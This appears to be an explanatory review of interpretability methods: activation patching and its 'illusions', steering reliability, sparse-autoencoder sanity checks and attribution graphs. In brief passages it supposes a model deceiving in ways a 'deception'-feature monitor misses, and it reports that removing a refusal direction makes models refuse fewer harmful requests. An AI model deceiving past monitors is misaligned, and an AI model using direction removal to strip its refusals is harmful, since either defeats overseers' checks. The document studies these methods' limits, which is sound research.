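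| What the researcher copies from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) | Result | Change in $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $a$ alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $b$ alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The part along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | +1 |
| The part along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal combines $a$, which tracks the concept but has no effect, with $b$, which has an effect but never varies. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. They call a direction like $a$ causally disconnected and one like $b$ dormant.

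Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. In one prompt, Mary and John go shopping, and the text breaks off just before it names the person to whom John gave some milk. The model should answer "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Earlier circuit research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues still searched this MLP using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They also searched the residual stream after layer 8, which does carry the information.

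The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100% no preference is left on average, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name.

| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

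The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation made the right answer slightly more likely. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. An MLP has many disconnected directions. This one maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP had learned to carry the position of the name.

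They found the same pattern for facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, a patch along one trained direction could change the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole MLP. They also showed that a well-known method of editing facts is closely related to such patches. A researcher can therefore overwrite a fact in a layer that doesn't store it, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

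### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that if patching along a direction changes the output, that is a fact about how the network works, and interpretability methods ought to find it. They would regard a well-supported case of this kind as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

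Their best argument uses a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number, direction (0, 0, 1), as the genuine carrier of the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along the shortened direction changes it only to 1.8, so the genuine direction fails the test for illusions.

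This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at a length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling the direction brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the mismatch worse. But after rescaling, the illusory direction in the toy network also passes the test. The output depends on only one direction in the space of the three numbers, and both candidates reduce to it once their disconnected parts are removed. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that this test doesn't separate genuine directions from illusory ones in every network. The conclusion about GPT-2 has other support, since patching the whole MLP also failed.

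Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. But even a sizeable effect should produce few flips, because the model starts out favouring the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in log-odds, still leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together would robustly change the answer.

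The reply is more convincing about the experiment with facts than about the one with names. In the facts experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may have learned only to return one answer. In the names experiment, they tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

The two sides have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-authored the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when the training overfits a small dataset.

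In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) address the dispute by measuring the effect of every trained direction against the effect of patching the whole activation. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, just as +1 and −1 add up to 0 in the two-number example. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Training that rewards a larger effect selects such parts. One published sentiment direction scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole activation scores 100%.

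They then changed only the training goal, so that directions were trained to match the effect of replacing the entire input instead of making the intended answer as likely as possible. At the last activation before the output, this removed most of the excess in fourteen models. Elsewhere in the network, trained directions sometimes changed the output even where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

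Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison doesn't settle whether such an effect is an illusion or a hidden causal structure. The remaining disagreement seems to be largely about the word "illusion". A network that responds to the diagonal does have that property, so Wu and colleagues can fairly call it a discovery. But patching the whole activation is better evidence of whether the model ordinarily uses the direction at that site.

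This problem mainly affects directions trained to change the output. In the two-number example, the difference between the two averages is (2, 0), and steering along it correctly leaves the output unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise find that, under simplifying assumptions, patching along a difference of means has no excess effect. However, they tested patching rather than steering, and adding a large multiple of any vector can still produce an activation that real text never produces.

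### How reliably steering works

Early demonstrations of steering mostly reported averages or striking examples. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on individual inputs, using dozens of multiple-choice datasets and two chat models. The size of the effect varied widely from question to question. On some datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on nearly half the questions. Part of the variation came from superficial factors, such as whether the intended answer was option A or option B.

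An average can hide the questions on which steering has the opposite effect. If steering raises the score for the intended answer by 3 on 60 questions and lowers it by 2 on 40, the average change is +1. Joshi and colleagues cite Tan's work as an example of a recurring gap, in which a probe is very accurate but steering along its direction doesn't change behaviour reliably.

Later research has explained some of the variation without removing it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of wording the prompts used to make the vector. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely and was often reversed on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the differences $h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$ for separate pairs pointed in similar directions. This is plausible because an average of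 differences that point in different directions represents few of them well. Researchers can check how similar the directions are before they steer.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports more encouraging results. The method starts with a short description of a trait, such as flattery, malice or a tendency to make things up. A language model then writes system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, and questions likely to reveal it. The vector is the average activation for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that don't. In two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, adding the vector produced the trait in answers to new questions.

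Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to measure the models' activations. The further an activation lay along the vector just before the model answered, the more strongly the answer tended to show the trait. Much of this correlation came from the difference between system prompts that encouraged the trait and those that discouraged it, and the correlation was weaker among prompts of one type. Similarly, deception probes sometimes detected the instruction to lie instead of the lie. A separate result is harder to explain this way. When further training changed a model's personality, the change in its behaviour was strongly correlated with how far its activations had shifted along the vector.

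A broader comparison was less favourable to steering. In a paper last revised in 2025, Bhalla and colleagues steered four small models with sparse features, probes, steering vectors and the logit lens, which uses the model's output weights to assign a direction to each word. Their 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", leave room for almost any topic, so they regard the results as a kind of upper bound. Even so, success varied between concepts and models. The logit lens did best on simple, concrete topics, and prompting the model did better than the interventions when the comparison took coherence into account.

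According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Bao and colleagues argued in 2026 that vectors trained to maximize the probability of a chosen output tend to overfit. These findings don't show that steering is useless as evidence, but claims about steering need to report the spread of effects and the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, as well as the average. Tan, Braun, Chen and Bhalla all tested fairly small open models, so it is unclear how well their results apply to the largest current systems.

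### Controls that make the result informative

The easiest way to control for the size of a steering vector is to steer with a random vector of the same length. But this test is easy to pass, because random vectors rarely point in directions along which the model's activations normally vary. A direction fitted to scrambled labels is a stricter control, and in Eftekharizadeh's experiment one such direction produced most of the effect of the direction fitted to the real labels.

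Researchers should also vary $\alpha$ and plot the effect against it, much as a drug trial compares several doses. With a good cooking vector, mentions of food should rise steadily as $\alpha$ increases and fall when it turns negative. Tan and colleagues used the slope of such a line to measure how well steering worked on each input. If nothing happens until $\alpha$ is large enough to garble the text, the vector has probably damaged the model rather than changed the intended concept.

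Removal tests something that addition can't, because it asks whether the model needed what was already there. Writing $\hat{v}$ for the vector scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}.$$

A direction can steer well and still fail this test, as one from Zou and colleagues did. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported a refusal direction that did better. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse fewer harmful ones.

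Removing a direction can also wrongly suggest that the model uses it. In the two-number example, removing the diagonal turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5). This changes $b$, and therefore the output, although the model never used the diagonal. Patching the whole activation exposes the mistake and needs no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise a related worry about safety, which nobody has yet tested properly. An edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress it by a route the model doesn't normally use and leave the original route intact.

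Side effects matter because the claim is about one concept. Bhalla and colleagues had a language model rate whether the steered text was grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt, and checked a sample of its ratings against people's. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. Tests of unrelated abilities can reveal damage even when the text is fluent. When Chen and colleagues steered against an unwanted trait, the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell. When they instead added the same vector during the training that caused the trait, the trait developed less and the models kept more of their ability.

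Researchers need held-out prompts to test steering as much as to test probes. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search overfitted when the training data contained only a few names. The best test prompts also change the format, for example by moving the intended answer from option A to option B or asking for a paragraph instead of a letter.

### When a probe and steering agree

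Many papers report that one direction both predicts a concept and controls it. Finding both rules out some explanations that one result alone would leave open. A direction that predicts the concept might only correlate with it and have no influence on the output, while steering might change the output by disrupting the model in a way unrelated to the concept.

However, the diagonal in the two-number example has both properties. A probe along it separates (1, 0) from (−1, 0) perfectly because of $a$, and patching along it changes the output because of $b$. Agreement between probing and patching therefore can't establish that the model uses the direction, at least when someone has searched for a direction with both properties.

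A successful steering experiment is stronger evidence when the researcher finds the direction from labels alone and tries steering only afterwards. The procedure then doesn't favour directions that happen to have an effect, so the experiment can fail, as it would for (2, 0). Even if it succeeds, the vector may include a second concept that accompanied the first in the training prompts. Agreement between the labels and the steering result also doesn't establish the fourth and fifth claims, that this is the main mechanism and that the result holds generally.

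Makelov and colleagues ran further tests on the trained direction they considered genuine, the one in GPT-2's residual stream. They separately worked out which direction most affects which of the two names the later heads attend to. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction was 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.03 for random ones. They also showed that the earlier heads known to pass on the name's position write to the trained direction. These tests gave evidence of where the signal came from and how later parts of the model used it, which neither a probe nor steering provides. The tests relied on a circuit that other researchers had already traced.

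## What a labelled feature or a traced circuit shows

The parts of that GPT-2 circuit were attention heads. When the parts are sparse features, people interpret the circuit using the features' labels. If a feature is wrongly labelled "Texas", an arrow to it from "Dallas" is misleading even if the measurement of the connection is correct.

### How a feature gets its name

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used the standard method, where one language model describes a feature and another grades the description. The first model was given up to 15 of the texts that activated the feature most strongly. The second was given only the description and 100 test texts, made up of 50 that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that did not. It had to identify the texts that activated the feature, and its accuracy is the feature's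 score.

Features from fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. This is only limited support for the features' names, because random inactive texts make the test easy. Suppose a feature is active only on soup recipes, which are 100 of every 100,000 texts, and its description is "cooking", which fits 2,000. In a test with 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones, about one of the inactive texts will be about cooking, so using the description would give about 99 correct answers out of 100. Across the full collection, the feature would be inactive on 95% of the texts that fit the description.

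The name also depends on the collection that supplied the top texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 with the BERT neuron that Hendrycks and Hiscott cite. For example, a feature along (1, 1) becomes more active as either of two numbers rises. Suppose the first number tracks cooking and is the only one that varies among recipes, while the second tracks legal language and is the only one that varies among contracts. The top recipes would then suggest the name "cooking", and the top contracts "legal language". Each name fits its own collection but omits the feature's response to the other number.

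Weak activations cause a similar problem. A feature that is very active on a few texts about the Byzantine Empire may be slightly active on thousands of texts about other things. A description based on the top 15 texts would not cover these. Testing the description on texts with varying activation strengths helps, but the average score over the 50 active texts can be high even if the description fits the weakly activating ones poorly.

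Sometimes a feature's description does not fit even the texts that activate the feature most. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) printed a random sample of features with their descriptions. The description of one feature from the language model Pythia-6.9B was a long list of punctuation marks and grammatical words that separate phrases. But in its top text, the feature was active on "in JDK", from a remark about Java software.

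### Feature absorption

A description can fit every text on which a feature is active and still mislead, because the feature may be inactive on other texts that the description fits. If a monitor relies on a feature labelled "deception" and the feature stays inactive, the model may be honest, or it may be deceiving in a way that doesn't activate the feature.

The training objective can itself produce such gaps. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). Its activation at "short" is (1, 1), because the word also starts with S. A dictionary with these two directions needs both at strength 1, so the penalty on strengths is 2. If the second entry instead points along (0.71, 0.71), that entry alone rebuilds the activation at strength 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41. Training therefore favours the second dictionary. Training an autoencoder that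 limits the number of active entries also favours it, because it needs only one active entry instead of two.

The first entry is still active on "sun" and "salt", so it will be labelled "starts with S", but it is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues named this failure "feature absorption" because the entry for the specific word has absorbed part of the general one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe such a feature as silently failing on part of what its label covers.

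The model still encodes the first letter of "short", and a linear probe along (1, 0) would read it correctly. The feature's failure on this one word would hardly change its usual score, because one word among thousands seldom turns up in 50 random texts. A researcher can check a spelling feature against a word list, but to check a deception feature they would first have to label many examples, and they could also use those labels to train a probe.

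### SAEs trained on random networks

If an SAE's features reflect what a model learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should produce worse features. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained word vectors, some had random weights throughout, and others were the models as they were before training. As a harsher control, the researchers replaced each token's word vector in the trained model with new random noise every time the token appeared.

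A language model wrote descriptions for 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. The researchers then marked tokens in a set of texts, some where the feature was active and some where it was not, and asked a language model which markings fitted the description. On Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. At the smallest model sizes, the random networks did worse relative to the trained ones.

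The features suggest why. A random network still turns the same token into a similar activation wherever it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for that token. In the network before training, one feature was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, essays or vehicle documents. In a copy with random weights, another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It is easy to predict when such a feature is active from a description that mentions the token.

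Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how far each feature's activation spread across different tokens, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation on its top texts. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and had accurate descriptions.

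SAE researchers had made much the same point in reply to the paper. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter writes that single-token features are the easiest to describe, and that the random-network features in the paper's appendix were all of this type. The commenter had earlier published a feature that tracks position in the text, and expects a random transformer to have no such feature. The thread also quotes a control from Anthropic's first SAE paper, in 2023. Anthropic's researchers found features for single tokens such as "span" and "nature" in a one-layer model with random weights, but could not make much sense of the other features.

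The replies are convincing. Heap and colleagues largely agree with them and don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their result shows only that a high average description score is not enough to conclude that an SAE has found something the model learned. Researchers often drew that conclusion from the score alone, so the result still counts against many published scores that have no random control. It gives little reason to doubt that the model learned a particular feature with an accurate description and a wide spread of tokens, such as one that is active on mentions of the Byzantine Empire in three languages.

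### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs in two other ways. They first used artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer because they had built each one from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 entries, and measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE rebuilds.

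In the more realistic version, some directions were active far more often than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequent, while TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%. Another type explained 67% of the variance but had an entry close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

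So an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions. The test may be unusually hard in one respect, because its activations combine 20 directions in 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions. The paper's main SAEs for a real model used 160 entries in 2,304 dimensions, or about one for every fourteen. But the test may be easier in another respect, because its directions were active independently of one another. Korznikov and colleagues point out that real concepts are correlated, which should make recovery harder.

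In a real model, nobody knows the true directions, so the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs that were kept partly random. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, training could move each direction, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at least 0.8. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixes what each feature responds to, and training adjusted only the thresholds and the decoder.

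The table gives results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. For sparse probing, the researchers trained a probe on only the one or five features that best separated examples of a concept from other texts. For causal editing, they copied feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The editing score averages how often the intended fact changed (the model now places Paris in Japan) and how often other facts stayed the same (Parisians still speak French).

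| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's main comparison, trained SAEs scored 0.90 on the accuracy of descriptions, 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.72 on causal editing. The best scores among the baselines, which were partly random SAEs, were 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three measures. The one with a fixed decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, and the one whose decoder could move scored 0.73 on causal editing but 0.66 on probing. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons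 on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The decoder that could move was also less random than it sounds, because training could still change its directions substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder was free to learn as well. The fixed encoder is the more relevant control for descriptions, which depend on when a feature is active. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained features averaged 0.90.

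Causal editing seems to be a weak test for a different reason. An edit that does nothing changes none of the intended facts and preserves all the others, so its average score is 0.5. At a later layer of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained ones. We can't tell whether a trained SAE's features are real from an experiment in which it barely does better than no edit.

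Two damaging results remain despite these objections. An encoder with random weights produced some features with good descriptions, and fixed random directions came within 0.03 of the trained SAE on single-feature probing. In a dictionary of 73,728 entries, some will match a concept by chance, so anyone who reports the best feature for a concept also needs to report the best feature from a random dictionary of the same size. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

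Chanin reaches a similar conclusion from within SAE research. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, he audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests, and finds that two of its measures should not be used and that the others are noisier than people assume. Small differences between SAEs' scores therefore deserve little weight.

### What the name says about the effect

An accurate label describes when a feature is active. Researchers often treat the label as a description of what the feature does, and expect, for example, that strengthening a "disclaimer" feature will produce disclaimers.

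The two-number example from the discussion of steering shows why this can fail. On real text, $a$ varied and $b$ was always 0. One model might output $a$ and another $a + 5b$. They would behave identically on all real text, so every correlation and description would be the same for both. But adding (0.1, 0.1) to the activation would raise the first model's output by 0.1 and the second's by 0.6.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an edit moves activations in a direction along which natural text never varies, observations alone can't determine the size of its effect, or even whether the effect is positive or negative. They propose estimating the effect from gradients instead:

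$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

$H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the edit makes to it, and $\nabla F(H)$ measures the output's sensitivity to a small change in each number in $H$. One backward pass computes this sensitivity for a prompt.

Guo and colleagues open with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B continues with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A standard kind of search, based on how activations vary with the output, ranked one feature first. Setting that feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter of the size of the first. Guo and colleagues say they chose the example after seeing the overall results.

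Those results cover eleven tasks and four model–SAE pairs, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The researchers set individual features to zero and checked whether the output rose or fell as predicted. Among features that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe fitted to each feature's activity.

The second figure is worse than a coin toss. The probe used the feature's activity only at the last token, whereas the edit removed the feature at every token but the first. If a feature is never active at the last token, the probe predicts no change, which cannot match a rise or a fall. Part of the gap may come from this design, and a probe that covered every token might do better. The theorem also applies rather easily to their data, because they grouped prompts so narrowly that no group in the evaluation had more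 than eleven, and eleven points vary along at most ten directions, out of thousands. The practical lesson is still sound. Anyone who plans to intervene on a feature should choose it by its estimated effect, and gradients give that estimate with little compute.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied feature names more directly. In the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B, the texts that most strongly activated one feature suggested the name "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases in which the model points out that it is only an AI. Without intervention, the model produced such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. Strengthening the feature lowered this rate, to zero at the strongest setting, although the name implied that the rate would stay high. At half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully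 coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, weakening a similar feature replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent.

They also suppressed three Qwen features together, named for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at the same setting left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three filled it with placeholder text. To check whether any edit of that size would do this, they compared the three features with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers (9.7%) with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) with random directions. The damage therefore came from those particular directions, though nobody would have predicted it from the features' names.

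These edits were very large. The one that produced the philosopher was about a third as long as the average activation in the prompt, and "suppressing" a feature meant subtracting a fixed amount at every token, even where the feature was inactive. The recipe result is therefore weak evidence that the model ordinarily uses representations of the cosmos to write recipes. Clean changes of voice may also be rare. A search through Qwen's 50 top-ranked features, with rules fixed in advance, found no further coherent case, because edits strong enough to change the voice usually garbled the text. The standard checks for garbling missed much of this, passing some answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

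A feature that has a name and has been steered successfully once may therefore still have quite different effects at other steering strengths. The two papers support using the texts that activate the feature most strongly to suggest a name, and a range of interventions to determine whether that name also describes the feature's effect.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

A circuit adds claims about how features are connected. The best-known way to trace these connections is Anthropic's attribution graph, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Each graph covers a single output token.

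**Replacing the MLPs.** An SAE rebuilds an activation. A transcoder is a similar network that reads the input to an MLP and predicts its output, so its features stand in for the computation itself. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

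Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$. The replacement model is the original model with these predictions in place of its MLP outputs.

On an 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence. To make the replacement match the original on a single prompt, the researchers add whatever the transcoder missed. If an MLP's output is (2.5, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2, 1), they add an error term of (0.5, 0). They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the scaling factors that keep activations to a standard size.

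The error terms guarantee that the adjusted model reproduces the original's output exactly, so this match is not evidence for the graph. In the graph, the error terms appear as nodes with no inputs, which mark the parts of the computation that remain unexplained.

**Measuring the connections.** With these things fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

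$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of it adds to the input of $t$. If "Dallas" has a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to "Texas", it contributes 3. All the contributions to "Texas" add up to its total input, which it then compares with its threshold.

Tracing even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between nodes. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. At the standard settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections usually remain, so researchers also group similar features by hand and name each group.

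The replacement model may compute the right answer in a different way from the original. To check, researchers push the original model's activations along a feature's direction and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results generally agreed qualitatively with their graphs, with some deviations. Others can now run such tests on public models with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool.

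Only the last step can show that the graph describes the original model, so the strength of the evidence for a published circuit depends mainly on how many of its connections researchers tested this way.

### A circuit for an invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model probably had not memorised the acronym and had to assemble it. The graph is as follows.

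1. Features at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" become active on those words.
2. Attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt. There it activates features for saying the first letter of each word in the right place: D first, A second and G third.
3. These three groups activate a feature for saying "DAG", which promotes that token. "DAG" is a single token for this model, so the three letters have to come together before it writes anything.
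4. The word features and the letter features also promote "DAG" directly, without going through the feature in step 3.
5. Separately, features for being inside an acronym, and inside one that starts with N, promote the output. They reflect the fact that the N is already there.

As in the Dallas example, a probe could not show these connections. Researchers can test them by weakening the features for "Digital". This should weaken the feature for D in first place, but not the features for A and G.

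The graph is incomplete. "National" has almost no influence in it, although the model must somehow register that this word is already accounted for. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where attention goes. Their method holds attention fixed, so it can show what information moved from "Group" to the end of the prompt but not why it moved. This leaves unexplained how the model selects the words to take letters from, which is arguably half the task of forming an acronym.

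The interpretation here also depends heavily on the features' names. People chose "say D first" after looking at when the features were active and which tokens they promote. Using the promoted tokens makes such names safer than names based only on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, because the promoted tokens are evidence of the feature's effect.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

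Suppose a model answers correctly whenever its score for the right token exceeds 3, and two attention heads each add 5. A circuit with only the first head reproduces every answer, and so does a circuit with only the second. Each circuit is faithful to the model's behaviour and contains nothing unnecessary, but it omits a head that adds as much to the score as the one it includes. Removing either head from the full model changes no answers, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

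Removing both heads would reveal the backup. But researchers don't know in advance which components compensate for each other, and 20 candidates give over a million combinations. The three features in Qwen may compensate for each other in this way, since suppressing any one of them did not remove the recipe.

Different methods also find different circuits in the same model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches down to individual neurons rather than stopping at whole heads and layers. Its circuits are smaller than those of earlier methods and perform the task equally well. It also finds that many neurons are irrelevant even inside components that coarser methods identified as important. The smaller circuits are more precise, but the larger ones had passed the same kind of performance test, so passing it did not show that every part of a circuit mattered.

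Sparse features also depend on the choice of dictionary. An SAE can represent cooking with one entry, or with two entries along the same direction, one for recipes and one for novels. Both options give the same reconstructed activations and the same total penalty, so training does not favor either. Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite Leask and colleagues, who found that no fixed set of basic features persists when the dictionary changes size. A circuit built from one dictionary may therefore have a node that does not exist in another dictionary.

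The same applies to attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues chose cross-layer transcoders partly because they give much simpler circuits, but note that ordinary transcoders or even raw neurons would also work. A cross-layer feature can stand in for something the model computes gradually over several layers, so some of the circuit's simplicity may come from the transcoder rather than the model.

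If weakening the "Digital" features reliably weakens the feature for D, that is still a fact about the model, whichever dictionary suggested the experiment. Non-uniqueness undermines the fourth of the five claims, that the circuit is *the* mechanism. Researchers can support that claim only by testing the circuit against a specific rival, using an intervention for which the two predict different results. For the acronym, one rival explanation is that the model recognises the three words as a block. If so, weakening the "Digital" features should disturb all three letters, not only the D.

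## How representative the published evidence is

The acronym graph describes how one model completed one prompt. Even if further tests confirmed every connection in it, researchers still wouldn't know how often the method works on other prompts. To find out, they have to define the full set of cases their claim covers (the population) and say how they drew their examples from it.

Interpretability claims usually generalize across features, prompts, concepts, layers and models, and a large sample of one doesn't make up for a tiny sample of another. For example, if a deception probe scores well on 2,000 answers that one model wrote in reply to one template, the result covers only that template and that model.

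Researchers select what to report at a different point in each method. Those using an SAE look through thousands of features and publish the ones whose texts share an obvious theme. Those tracing circuits try several prompts and publish the graphs they can interpret. Those training probes tend to pick a concept that already has labels, then report the layer with the best score. Those steering a model also choose how strongly to steer. These choices aren't dishonest, but they affect what a reader can conclude from the examples.

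### Matching the labels by luck

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features and none of them has anything to do with cooking. Each feature is active on any given text with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. A researcher labels ten texts, five about cooking and five about other things, and searches for features that are active on exactly the cooking texts. A single feature matches all ten labels with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the expected number of perfect matches is

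$$16{,}384 \times 2^{-10} = 16.$$

The researcher could publish any of these 16 as a "cooking feature". With 20 labels, the expected number of perfect matches falls to 0.016, so at most about one such search in 64 would find one. The table also includes a dictionary of 30 million features, roughly the number Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Labels | Chance matches among 16,384 features | Chance matches among 30 million features |
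|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | about 29,000 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 29 |
| 30 | 0.00002 | 0.03 |

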